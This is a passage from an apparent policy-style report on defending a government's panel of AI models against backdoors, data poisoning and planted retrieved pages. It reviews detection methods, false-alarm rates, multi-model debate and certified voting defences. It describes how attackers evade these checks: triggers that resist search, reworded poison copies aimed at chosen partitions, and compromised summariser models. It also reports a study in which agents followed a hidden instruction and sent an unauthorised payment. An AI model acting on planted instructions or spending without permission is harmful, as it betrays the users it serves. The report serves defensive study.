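Li and colleagues tested CleanGen on five backdoors in models with 7 billion parameters. The backdoors worked in 20–77% of attempts without a defence and in 0–3% with CleanGen. On ordinary prompts, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens, and generating text took about 30% longer on average. The reference model can have backdoors of its own, but the same attacker must not have compromised both models.

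Later tests showed that CleanGen's success depends heavily on what the attacker plants. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), CleanGen used a clean reference model to cut the success rates of three newer attacks from 90% or more to zero. But *Merge Hijacking* (2025) found that it still let about 70% of attacks through when the planted output was an ordinary-looking wrong answer to the task. A likely reason is that a probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio can reach 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 5% or less. If the reference model assigns a 10% probability to the village having fallen, the ratio can't exceed 10, even if the suspect model assigns it 100%. CleanGen is therefore better at stopping strange insertions than plausible lies, which the minister has most reason to fear.

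The reference model must also divide text into the same tokens as the suspect model. Li and colleagues ensured this by using models from the same Llama family for both roles. Models from one family may share pretraining data, so the comparison could miss poison that entered during pretraining. CleanGen also needs the model's probabilities as it generates text, which in practice favours models that the ministry runs on its own computers.

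*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) gives a clean model and its backdoored version the same prompts and ranks internal features by how much their activity differs between the two. Because the prompts contain the trigger, this step is more useful for studying a known backdoor than for discovering an unknown one.

Backdoors are much harder to detect without a trusted model for comparison. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters and tried to recover the triggers without one. Three automated search methods never found them. Testing about 24,000 candidate tokens one by one did reveal the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A real defender could not be sure the list included it, particularly if the trigger was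 a phrase of several words. Some of the backdoors had no special phrase and made a model hostile whenever the conversation concerned a particular person. If one of the minister's three models had such a backdoor, disagreement with the other two could still expose it.

### Comparing programs

A ministry may also ask its models to write software, such as a program that sorts incoming reports. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports that existing defences do not address stealthy poisoning of models that write code. In *Beyond Trusting Trust*, McDanel (2025) proposes having several separately trained models write the same program, then scoring each version with the models that did not write it. Each version's score is the logarithm of its cross-model perplexity, averaged over those other models. The ministry would keep the version with the lowest score,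 on the theory that uncorrupted models give malicious code a low probability and therefore a high score.

McDanel explicitly assumes that the models' origins differ enough that they don't share the same hidden weakness, and that the malicious part is large compared with the whole program. The second assumption is needed because the score is an average, so a small malicious part has little effect on it in a long program. In the earlier four-token example, a single token with a probability of 0.02 raised the perplexity from 1.2 to 3.0. In a program of 40 tokens where all the others have a probability of 0.9, the same change raises it only from 1.12 to 1.22. Real programs are far longer, and an honest but less conventional solution could easily score worse than a malicious one.

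The proposal includes no experiment, but one of Li and colleagues' backdoors hints at what to expect. It made a model insert a short planted command into its code. CleanGen blocked the attack by checking each token separately, but it replaced a smaller share of tokens when the trigger was present than when it was absent. An alarm based on overall disagreement would therefore have given a weaker signal when the trigger was present. Running the programs on the same inputs and comparing their results avoids this problem because even a short malicious command may change the result, but only if one of the inputs activates it.

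### How many alarms are real

Even a sensitive alarm can be nearly useless if tampering is rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that false alarms are the limiting factor for systems that watch computer networks for intruders. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick.

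Suppose an adversary has tampered with the evidence for one in every 1,000 questions that the ministry asks. Disagreement sets off the alarm for 90% of those questions, and honest disagreement sets it off for 20% of the others. By Bayes' rule,

P(tampering | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.2) = 0.0045

Fewer than one alarm in 200 comes from tampering. If honest disagreement set off the alarm only 2% of the time, about one alarm in 23 would.

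| False-alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 questions | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 201 | 1 in 223 |
| 5% | 51 | 1 in 56 |
| 2% | 21 | 1 in 23 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1 in 2 |

Detecting more attacks barely increases the share of alarms that are real. If the alarm detected every attack but still had a 20% false-alarm rate, one alarm in 201 would be real instead of one in 223.

The 20% rate may be optimistic for a large panel. The nine models in Kohli's test all gave the same answer to only 319 of 1,000 ordinary questions, so an alarm triggered by any disagreement would have gone off for the other 681. Adding models to a panel makes it more likely to detect a planted falsehood but also more likely to raise a false alarm.

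The AUROC figures lead to a similar conclusion. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.73 that catches 90% of errors also flags about 66% of correct answers. Catching 90% of errors with a 20% false-alarm rate would require an AUROC of about 0.93, and a 2% rate would require about 0.99. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the average results for cross-model perplexity are far below what the ministry would need.

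What counts as an acceptable rate depends on how many questions there are and how much work it takes to check each alarm. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that researchers still had no clear idea what a low false-alarm rate was. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that even a 1% rate produces thousands of false alarms a day on a busy computer network. A ministry that asks 200 questions a day would get two false alarms at that rate, and about 40 at a rate of 20%. Two telephone calls a day would be manageable, but 40 would take up much of someone's working day, and after 200 innocent explanations in a row that person may stop investigating properly.

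A false alarm about tampering can still be useful. If two models contradict each other on a factual question, at least one of them is wrong, so an investigation meant to rule out an attack may correct an ordinary mistake. Comparing models is therefore easier to justify as a general quality check than as a way to detect sabotage alone.

### Improving the odds

The staff can first compare each disagreement with how often that panel usually disagrees on the subject. Their models might differ on casualty estimates 40% of the time but on who holds a village only 3% of the time, so an alarm that treated both alike would mostly report casualty estimates. To learn these rates, the ministry has to keep every model's answers to every question, as the project in *Beyond Leaderboards* does, so that it can look up past disagreements without repeating the questions.

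It can also limit the alarm to questions that an adversary is likely to attack. If one in 20 questions about contested villages involved tampering, 19% of alarms on those questions would be real even at a false-alarm rate of 20%, and 70% at a rate of 2%. However, the alarm would no longer cover attacks on subjects that nobody had thought to include.

A sudden change in a model's output is more suspicious than a constant difference between models. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, suggest that hospitals compare a diagnostic model with its own two previous versions and with models from other vendors. If the newest version began to miss pneumonia in one group of patients, radiologists would review the cases on which it disagreed with the older ones. Abtahi and colleagues describe all these arrangements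 as theoretical, and nobody has validated them in a clinic.

The minister's staff could do something similar by asking the panel the same 100 questions about the front every morning. If the models normally disagree on two of them, independent chance variation would produce nine or more disagreements less than once in 5,000 mornings. Real events also cause sudden changes, however, because some models find fresh reports before others do. A change that follows a new release of one model suggests that training is the cause. Otherwise, search results are the more likely cause.

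The most useful follow-up may be to ask which source divides the models. Abtahi and colleagues propose a version of this for hospitals that train a model jointly, in which staff look for the hospital whose local model causes most of the disagreement. The ministry can look for a document instead:

1. List the pages that each model read before it answered.
2. Give all the models the same pages and ask again. If they now agree, the difference probably came from the evidence.
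3. Remove the pages one at a time. If a model's answer changes when one page is missing, that page needs a closer look.

Suppose a single page from an unknown site causes the disagreement in 80% of real attacks but only 5% of honest disagreements. Finding such a page multiplies the odds of tampering by 0.8/0.05, or 16. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, this raises the probability of tampering from one in 23 to about 42%, and at a rate of 20%, from one in 223 to about 7%. These figures are invented, and a ministry would have to learn the real ones from its own investigations. The third step can also fail if the adversary has planted the same claim on several pages, because removing any one of them leaves the others in place.

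### Who is right, and whether anyone interfered

Comparing models' answers cannot establish which model is right. The one that disagrees with the rest may be the only one that is correct, or all of them may be wrong in different ways. Hamidieh and colleagues give an example in which two models each confidently gave a different false answer to the same question.

CleanGen avoids this problem by always using the reference to correct the other model, which assumes that the reference is more trustworthy. If that assumption is false, the method can do harm. For example, a sound model might give "held" a probability of 0.9 while a reference with an active backdoor gives it 0.01. The ratio would be 90, so CleanGen would replace the correct word with the reference's prediction.

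The staff also cannot infer tampering from a wrong answer, because the error may be accidental. A call to the district will show whether the village has fallen. To find out whether somebody planted the false report, investigators need evidence from outside the models, such as who registered the site, when its pages first appeared and whether other sites published the same text within the hour.

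## When disagreement fails as a warning

Comparing the models' answers protects the minister only if an attack makes them disagree and somebody investigates the disagreement before she acts. This safeguard can fail in at least five ways, and an adversary may also cause disagreement on purpose.

### One source behind every answer

When every model relies on the same corrupted source and has little other information, the models agree, so there is no disagreement to reveal the problem. This is more likely in data voids, where few sources cover a topic. Choosing different models may not help, because inputs crafted against one model often affect others. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Becker, Wahle and colleagues found that false passages written by any one of three models lowered the accuracy of all three.

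A unanimous panel can therefore look far more reliable than it is. About one in eleven of the unanimous answers that Kohli collected was wrong, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been wrong in only one of every 10,000 unanimous answers. Giving more weight to the more reliable models hardly helped. Even with access to the correct answers, established methods for combining votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent models.

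The ministry can check a random sample of the answers on which its models agree. If the panel's unanimous answers were wrong as often as in Kohli's test, 30 checks would have a 94% chance of finding at least one error. Because attacks are rare, random checks will mostly find accidental mistakes. The staff should also phone the district before the minister relies on a unanimous answer to do something she can't easily reverse, such as a withdrawal.

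### Distortions within the normal range

An adversary can also avoid triggering a warning by changing an answer only slightly. This works when answers already vary a lot without tampering. For example, the Global Disinformation Index asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times and got four kinds of answer. If tampering had removed a caveat from one of those answers, someone comparing them would have had no reason to notice.

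Suppose the staff ask two models how likely the village is to hold for another week. Without tampering, each model's estimates vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The two will differ by more than 28 points about 5% of the time, so the staff set the alarm at that threshold. If tampering then lowers one model's estimates by 8 points, the alarm goes off only about 9% of the time, compared with 5% before.

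The same distortion is much easier to see over many questions. If the variation is independent from one question to the next, the average difference between the models over 100 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a steady shift of 8 points would stand out. The ministry should track each model's slant over time, in its recommendations as well as its factual answers, since false training documents can affect one without the other. Tracking can reveal a lasting slant from training, but not a planted page that distorts a single answer.

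For a single answer, it helps to look at how close the estimate is to the point that would change the decision. If the minister would withdraw once the chance of holding fell below 40%, a shift from 45% to 37% matters more than one from 90% to 70%. The staff should check any estimate close to 40%, even if the models agree.

### False alarms that wear out the staff

When tampering is rare, most alarms are false, and the people who investigate them learn to expect an innocent explanation. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. Suppose an official initially considers every possible share of real alarms equally likely. After 50 false alarms in a row, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/52 chance, or about 2%, that the next one is real. That estimate may be right on average, but it gives the official little reason to respond quickly during a real attack.

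Neglect can cancel out the benefit of a sensitive alarm. If the alarm goes off for 90% of attacks but the staff properly investigate only half of all alarms, they catch 45% of attacks. With a stricter alarm that goes off for 60% of attacks, they would catch more if there were few enough false alarms for them to properly investigate every alarm.

A program can handle the first steps, such as repeating the question and giving every model the same pages, and pass on to staff only the disagreements that these steps don't explain. The ministry could also test its staff by inserting a few false answers and counting how many they investigate, much as some airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert. It would have to identify each test before the answer reached the minister.

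### A mistake in the summary

If the minister sees only a summary, a model that writes it badly can hide a disagreement the panel revealed. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested this with seven models. Three answered first, three more revised their work, and the last wrote the final answer. In the worst case they report, the first six models had each seen part of a text and the last had seen none of it. Final answers were correct 92.8% of the time when all the models were honest, but only 44.3% when one of the revising models argued for a wrong answer. Without help, the last model scored 37.9%.

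Larger models were more robust in the final role but still lost accuracy. More recent models may do better. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five models discuss a question and a sixth produce the final answer, then made three of the five argue for the same wrong answer. When all six were copies of GPT-4o, the system got 28.3% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly wrong. With GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 3.3%. Each percentage comes from only about 50 to 60 questions.

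The sixth model can do better than a majority vote if it weighs the evidence. In one case, three of the five members had read fabricated documents and named the wrong person. The sixth compared the evidence and chose the correct answer, which the other two had given. But when Liu and colleagues put the sixth model itself under the adversary's control and instructed it to ignore the other models, every final answer was wrong. This is unsurprising given the instruction, but it shows how much the system depends on the sixth model.

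The ministry can reduce this dependence by comparing the separate answers before any model summarises them, and by showing the minister the answers beside the summary. A model that writes the summary should have access to the original documents so that it can check the others' claims, but it should not be able to take action itself. In another of Liu's tests, a user asked only for a change of address, but a document contained a hidden instruction to open an old bill, which included a request for payment. A single model opened the bill without permission, but it changed the address and paid nothing. When five models discussed the same task, two recommended the payment at first, all five supported it afterwards, and a sixth model sent the money.

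### Agreement after discussion

Models can abandon correct answers when they see other models' answers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, asked 23 open models to answer questions alone, then told each model that four others agreed on a different answer. When the others were wrong, the models switched to their answer on 22.8% of the general knowledge questions they had first got right. The rate was 54.8% on difficult science questions and 71.0% on short factual questions. A single wrong answer from another model changed between 11.2% and 42.5% of correct answers.

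The models switched answers most often when they could not check which answer was right. Among the factual questions, they switched more often on numbers and dates than on people's names. A question about who held a village this morning would be similarly hard to check from memory.

Labels identifying who gave an answer also affect whether models adopt it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani gave 12 open models wrong answers from seven supposed participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels, 16.7% when the labels placed them in the model's own group, and 7.6% when the labels placed them in another group. Even the meaningless labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had an effect. When one outsider gave the correct answer, conformity with the model's own group rose to 21.4%. A lone dissenting model from another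 developer might therefore fail to correct the rest. Hiding the developers' names would stop an adversary from exploiting this bias, but it would also remove the models' extra resistance to outsiders.

Honest models resisted much better in Liu's experiments, where at most 3.26% of those that began with a correct answer switched to a wrong one. One likely reason is that they could look up documents, while Hussain and Nielbo's models had only their memory and the others' claims. Another possible reason is that each honest model in Liu's experiments had at least one other honest model in its group. In Hussain and Nielbo's test, a single correct answer among the group's wrong ones reduced switching on general knowledge questions from 22.8% to 15.3%.

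A ministry needs to know whether discussion works better than a vote on separate answers. Becker and colleagues tested this with groups of three copies of one model. They gave a false passage to none, one, two or all three copies, and repeated the test with three different models. When one copy had read the passage, discussion was never significantly better than a vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse. The misled copy was no more persuasive than any other dissenter, but it disagreed more often. Its answer prevailed far more often when it spoke last (24–62% of cases) than when it spoke first (0–17%).

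Discussion helped when two or all three copies had read the passage, improving accuracy by up to 24 percentage points over separate votes, though not for every model and task. But when all three had read the passage, they were still 16 to 45 points less accurate after discussion than one copy that had not read it.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested mixed groups of small models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. None of the models was deceptive, but some were much weaker than others. Discussion lowered the accuracy of the majority vote in 21 of 30 comparisons, in the worst case from 40% to 28%. Many of the changes were within the margin of error. The group with one model from each developer had mixed results.

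| Questions | Vote on separate answers | Vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday reasoning | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| General knowledge | 57.8% | 63.4% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 86.8% | 90.2% |

Discussion between models can hide the disagreement that would have served as a warning, even when it improves accuracy. *SLMJury* (2026) describes debates among copies of a small model. When the copies initially disagreed, the others talked a correct one out of its answer 35–40% of the time. Anyone who saw only the final round would have missed many of these disagreements. The minister's staff should therefore record each model's answer and check for disagreement before the models see each other's work. They can then use discussion to find out why the answers differ.

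Longer discussions may make models rely more on the documents they received, true or false. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on questions with true documents rose from 70% after one round of debate to 96% after five. With falsified documents, it fell from 57.3% to 45.3%.

Instructing models to stand firm has a similar drawback. Hussain and Nielbo found that the strongest published method helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on general knowledge questions, but made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction. Having the model work through the question first improved both figures, but only on subjects such as mathematics, where it could derive the answer itself. Becker and colleagues had more success adding one sentence to warn that the extra information might be unreliable. The warning raised accuracy under voting by up to 18 points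 when all three copies had read the false passage, and did no measurable harm when the passage was true.

### What a panel costs an attacker

A panel might still be worthwhile if it made an attack harder. Suppose each attempt to corrupt a source has a 50% chance of working. An attacker would then need two attempts on average to corrupt one shared source and six to corrupt three separate ones. Tripling the effort may not do much to stop a state that has time to keep trying.

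The risk of discovery makes a larger difference. In the last two rows of the table, the campaign is assumed to end as soon as anyone notices an attempt.

| | One shared source | Any two of three separate sources | All three separate sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts needed | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Success with one attempt per source | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Success if 10% of attempts are noticed | 82% | 67% | 55% |
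| Success if 30% of attempts are noticed | 54% | 29% | 16% |

These figures are invented and assume the attempts are independent, but they suggest that separate sources protect a panel best when somebody is watching them. They also show a weakness of majority voting, because an adversary who needs to mislead only two models and has one attempt at each of the three sources is as likely to succeed as against a single shared source.

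Becker's experiment offers some evidence that confining a falsehood to one model limits the damage. On commonsense questions, giving the false passage to one of the three copies reduced accuracy about a quarter as much as giving it to all three. On factual questions, it reduced accuracy 8–35% as much.

An attacker will take the cheapest route, however. To mislead all three models or replace their answers, the minimum cost is roughly

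cost of attack = min(shared source, sum of the three separate sources, summary)

Adding a fourth model with its own source raises only the middle term. If an attacker can more cheaply corrupt a shared search index or the model that writes the summary, the fourth model adds nothing to the attacker's cost, and the ministry would do better to protect that component.

### Disagreement as the adversary's aim

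Some adversaries would be satisfied with confusion. Suppose the village really is about to fall and the minister must decide tonight whether to evacuate it. The adversary only needs her to wait until the road is cut, even if she never believes the village is safe. If a planted report has a 20% chance of fooling each of three models independently, it fools all three only 0.8% of the time but at least one 49% of the time. With nine models, the chance of fooling at least one is 87%. If the ministry waits for every model to agree, adding models therefore makes it easier to stall, even though it makes the whole panel harder to fool.

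In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of models to settle on a number that one of the honest members had proposed. When they added one to four saboteurs to a group of eight honest models, the saboteurs mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to a wrong number. Merely warning of possible saboteurs, when there were none, reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. The experiment used only two models from one family, and real advice is more complicated than choosing a number.

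To keep a few faulty machines from disrupting the rest, engineers have long used filters that ignore the most extreme proposals. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that such filters restored agreement among language models when every model could communicate with every other. A ministry could use a similar rule for estimates of troop numbers or distances. It wouldn't work for a yes-or-no question, which has no extreme values to discard.

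For those questions, the ministry can decide in advance how long to investigate and what to do if the doubt remains. Always waiting would give the adversary what it wants, so the default should depend on which mistake would be worse. If the staff still can't reach the district by midnight, the minister might evacuate civilians but leave her troops in place. An adversary that knew this rule could try to provoke an unnecessary evacuation, so the ministry should keep its deadlines and defaults secret.

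## Splitting the evidence so that one poisoned source reaches one vote

A panel of commercial models resists poisoning only to the extent that its developers happen to use different data. A ministry that trains its own models, or chooses what they are given, can deliberately divide the data so that each planted item affects only one vote. It can then calculate how many planted items an answer can withstand, whatever those items contain.

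### One model for each part of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed the method for programs that classify images. A ministry that wanted to train models to judge from past reports whether a village is held or has fallen could apply it in four steps:

1. Choose the number of parts, for example eleven.
2. Run each report through a hash function, which turns a text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Divide the number by eleven and use the remainder to decide which part the report belongs to.
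3. Train a separate model on each part, with fixed settings, so that the same reports always produce the same model.
4. Ask all eleven models the question and take the answer with the most votes.

The hash must depend only on the report itself. If the ministry assigned reports to parts by their position in a list, one planted report could push all the later ones into different parts and change every model. With the hash, adding or deleting a report changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

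Suppose the models vote 8 to 3 that the village is held. At worst, a planted report turns one vote for "held" into a vote for "fallen", which makes it 7 to 4. A second makes it 6 to 5, and only a third can reverse the result. In general, if the leading answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, then *s* planted reports leave at least *a* − *s* votes against at most *b* + *s*. The answer cannot change as long as

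*a* − *s* > *b* + *s*, or *s* < (*a* − *b*)/2

The 8 to 3 vote therefore survives any two planted reports. Even a unanimous vote of eleven survives only five, because no vote can withstand changes to more than half the models. Rewriting an existing report counts as two changes, since the old version is removed from one part and the new one may be placed in another.

This guarantee, which researchers call a certificate, holds even if the adversary knows the method and has rehearsed the attack. It also doesn't require the ministry to start with clean data. If no more than two of its reports are planted, the vote would have had the same result without them. But the certificate does not show that the answer is right, and the same guarantee applies to an answer that is wrong by accident.

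### What the guarantee costs

Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, so it is less accurate than a model trained on everything. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on images of handwritten digits and on small photographs of ten kinds of object. The last column shows how many changes could be made to the training data with the vote still guaranteed to stay correct on at least half of the test images.

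| Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

More parts raise the limit on the guarantee but weaken the models. For the photographs, going from 50 parts to 250 made both the accuracy and the guarantee worse. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, suggest a rule of thumb for roughly how many parts the data can support, which is to divide the number of training items by the number a model needs to learn the task. By that rule, the method suits well-documented subjects. If the ministry has a dozen reports about a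 village and splits them eleven ways, most of its models will have almost no information about the village.

Training need not take longer, because each model sees less data and can be smaller. Wang and Feizi trained sixteen small image models in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model, but the sixteen took nearly six times as long to classify the test images. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a conjecture that, if true, means partition voting with the most data-efficient models comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection.

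### Dividing a language model's training

Language models need so much text that splitting their pretraining data is much harder. To make eleven models that are each as good as one leading model, the ministry would need roughly eleven times as much text and computing power.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split only the fine-tuning data. They divided 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing the right software tool into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small open model on each. By voting, the copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. For the median test question, an adversary would have to change at least 249 examples to make the copies vote for a different tool. Each answer took 150 seconds on one processor instead of 0.3, though running the copies in parallel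 on enough processors could remove the delay.

All 500 models, however, started from the same pretrained model. This preserved accuracy, but a backdoor in the pretraining data could have affected every vote, so the guarantee depends on having good reason to trust that data. Levine and Feizi's second method makes a similar trade-off. It assumes that an adversary can corrupt only the labels on the photographs, so every model can learn from all the photographs and only the labels need dividing. With 250 parts, the vote was then right 90.3% of the time instead of 55.7%.

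Written answers are also harder to protect than a choice between tools, because each token influences the next. Ghitu and Wicker's models vote on every token before any of them continues. With a set of human preferences divided into 20 parts, the basic method guaranteed only about the first six tokens on average against one poisoned comparison, and less than one token against nine. The guarantee against a particular harmful continuation lasted longer, for 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned comparison and eight or nine tokens with nine poisoned comparisons. A ministry could therefore give a stronger guarantee that a briefing will not contain a specific false sentence than that its wording will stay unchanged.

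### One answer for each page

Retrieved pages are easier to divide because nobody has to train a model. An assistant normally puts all its search results into one prompt, where a single planted page can include an instruction to ignore the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which instead has the model answer the question once for each page, or small group of pages, and then combines the answers.

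For a yes-or-no question, it takes a vote across the pages. Suppose the assistant reads the top ten pages, and an adversary plants two pages that displace the two lowest-ranked genuine ones. If six of the other eight pages yield the answer "held" and two yield "fallen", the planted pages can only narrow the vote to 6 to 4. The answer is safe whenever the lead among the remaining genuine pages is larger than the number of planted pages.

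Longer answers need another way of counting, because models can word the same answer differently. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, discards those that appear in too few answers, and has the model write a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the pages. Under the default settings, if all ten pages produced an answer, a keyword had to appear in at least two of the answers, so a single planted page could not introduce a keyword that no other answer contained.

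Xiang and colleagues tested the method on pages from Google Search, with one planted page among ten. On 100 short-answer questions with no attack, a small Mistral model was right 71% of the time with the defence, compared with 69% when it read all the pages together. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would be right whatever the planted page contained. For multiple-choice questions, they could prove this for 71%. The two attacks they tried succeeded at most 15% of the time against the defended models, while one had succeeded up to 100% of the time without the defence. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with the defence.

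Stronger attacks have appeared since. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports an attack that needs only one planted document. It succeeded on 20–43% of questions against a defence of this type.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the information that a keyword count loses. It also gets a separate answer from each page, but a second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The method finds the largest set of pages whose answers do not contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked pages if two sets are the same size, and gives those pages to the model for a final answer. The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on one set of questions when one of the ten pages contained planted instructions.

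| Method | No attack | Planted page ranked first | Planted page ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages together | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| Largest consistent set | 76% | 70% | 76% |

The difference was larger for written biographies, where the consistent set scored 80 out of 100 without an attack and RobustRAG scored 61. *PRA-RAG* (2026) represented combinations of pages as points in a space of meanings and chose a point close to most of those points. In one test with a fifth of the pages poisoned, 1% of attacks succeeded and 68% of answers were right.

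### Reworded copies of one falsehood

All these guarantees hold only up to a certain number of poisoned documents, but an adversary can write as many as it likes. Identical copies do no extra harm in Levine and Feizi's method, because they have the same hash and end up in the same part. But changing a single word gives a copy a new hash, which probably puts it in a different part. If the fake institute publishes ten versions of its claim about the 1991 vote, they will reach about seven of eleven parts on average. In the 8 to 3 example, where changing three votes is enough to reverse the result, they would reach about five of the eight models that had voted correctly.

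An adversary who knows the hash function can reach three votes with three versions of a poisoned document, by rewording each version until it lands in the intended part. Keeping the function secret would prevent this targeting, but ten versions would still land in many different parts.

The ministry could hash the name of the website instead of the text. Five hundred articles on the fake institute's site would then affect one vote. This works only if the adversary has few sites, and the Pravda network's 370 sites would almost certainly reach all eleven parts. The ministry could also divide the data by date. Wang and Feizi's Temporal Aggregation method trains each model on data from a different period, so a campaign that starts late or ends quickly reaches only some of them. The ministry would have to use the date on which it collected each page, because an adversary can put any date on its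 own articles.

If documents were grouped by content to keep rewordings together, each document's group would depend on the other documents. A planted page could then move genuine ones between parts, and Levine and Feizi's proof would no longer apply. The same is true of the method that Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025) propose in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, which assigns each item according to how suspicious it looks compared with the rest of the data. They found that this resisted poisoning better than hashing, but tested it only on simple yes-or-no classifiers that work with tables of data.

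Voting can still help when poison has reached every part. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, which almost certainly put some in all 20 parts. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 49% of the time against a single model and 6% against the vote. One likely reason is that an attack that sways each model less than half the time will usually fail to sway a majority. An attack that swayed each model more often could therefore succeed, and no certificate would rule that out.

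### When most pages are planted, or silent

RobustRAG's guarantee no longer holds when five of the ten pages are planted. Shen and colleagues' proof holds only when at most 20% are planted, although their method still worked fairly well in a test with 40%. Xiang and colleagues point out that if planted pages outnumber useful ones, even a person who had only the same pages could not reliably find the right answer.

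In a data void, planted pages can realistically outnumber genuine ones, and separating the pages can then make the answer worse. Suppose seven planted pages report the village's capture and three genuine pages deny it. Shen and colleagues' method keeps the largest consistent set, so it would discard the genuine pages before the model wrote its final answer. A model that had read all ten might at least have mentioned the contradiction.

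One planted page may decide the answer if the others don't address the question. Both methods prompt the model to answer "I don't know" when a page has no relevant information, and then ignore that answer. If nine pages describe the region without mentioning who holds the village, the planted tenth page provides the only vote. The ministry could count the other nine as votes for "no evidence" so that a single page could never win, but then the first true report of a capture would lose too.

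### When no single page has the answer

Suppose the minister asks whether supplies can still reach the village by road. One page says the road crosses a certain bridge, and another says shelling destroyed that bridge last night. A model that reads the pages separately will answer "I don't know" both times, so the method discards both pages, even though together they contain the answer. Even without this separation, answers that combine several documents are easily disrupted. *RARE* (2025), a test of 48,322 questions about finance, economics and policy, found that models generally coped less well with altered questions and documents when the answer required combining facts.

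Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one page could answer. For harder questions, they suggest taking a separate vote on each part. For example, one vote could cover which bridge the road crosses and another whether that bridge is intact. The final answer is then safe only if both votes are. Putting three pages in each group would also help when the two relevant pages land in the same group, but ten pages would then give only four votes, and a single planted page would control one of them. Advice on whether to withdraw depends on so many documents that neither approach would help much.

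### Why a commercial panel has no certificate

The formula for the vote margin assumes that each source reaches one model. If a source can reach up to *m* models, *s* poisoned sources can change *ms* votes, and the answer is safe only while

*s* < (*a* − *b*)/(2*m*)

The 8 to 3 vote survives two poisoned sources when *m* = 1, one when *m* = 2, and none when *m* = 3. If the minister's three commercial models all agree, their three-vote lead would survive one poisoned source only if no source could reach more than one of them. Since the developers do not disclose their data, the ministry has to assume that one source could reach all three.

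Models with overlapping training data can still have a guarantee against poisoning. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each item to several models and proves a stronger guarantee than the original method, because its designers decide in advance which models receive which items. A ministry does not get that control by buying more models. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) similarly proposes restricting what each AI agent in a group may see, because the agents can amplify a poisoned text if they all read it.

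The ministry can control retrieval even with commercial models if it runs the search itself and turns off the models' own web access. Suppose it has ten pages from ten unrelated publishers. If it divides them among three models and takes a vote, one planted page cannot overturn a unanimous answer, but two might. If it asks one model about each page separately, a unanimous answer can withstand up to four planted pages, but corrupted training in that model could affect all ten votes. Asking all three models about every page takes thirty short queries. Staff can then count votes across pages to limit the effect of planted ones, and compare the models' totals to look for a problem in one model's training.

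## National models trained on curated national corpora

A sovereign model is one that a state commissions, funds or controls to avoid depending on foreign developers. The government can choose the training data for such a model, whereas it cannot check what a commercial model was trained on. On the minister's panel, a sovereign model could be the only one whose training data a manipulation campaign on the open web does not reach.

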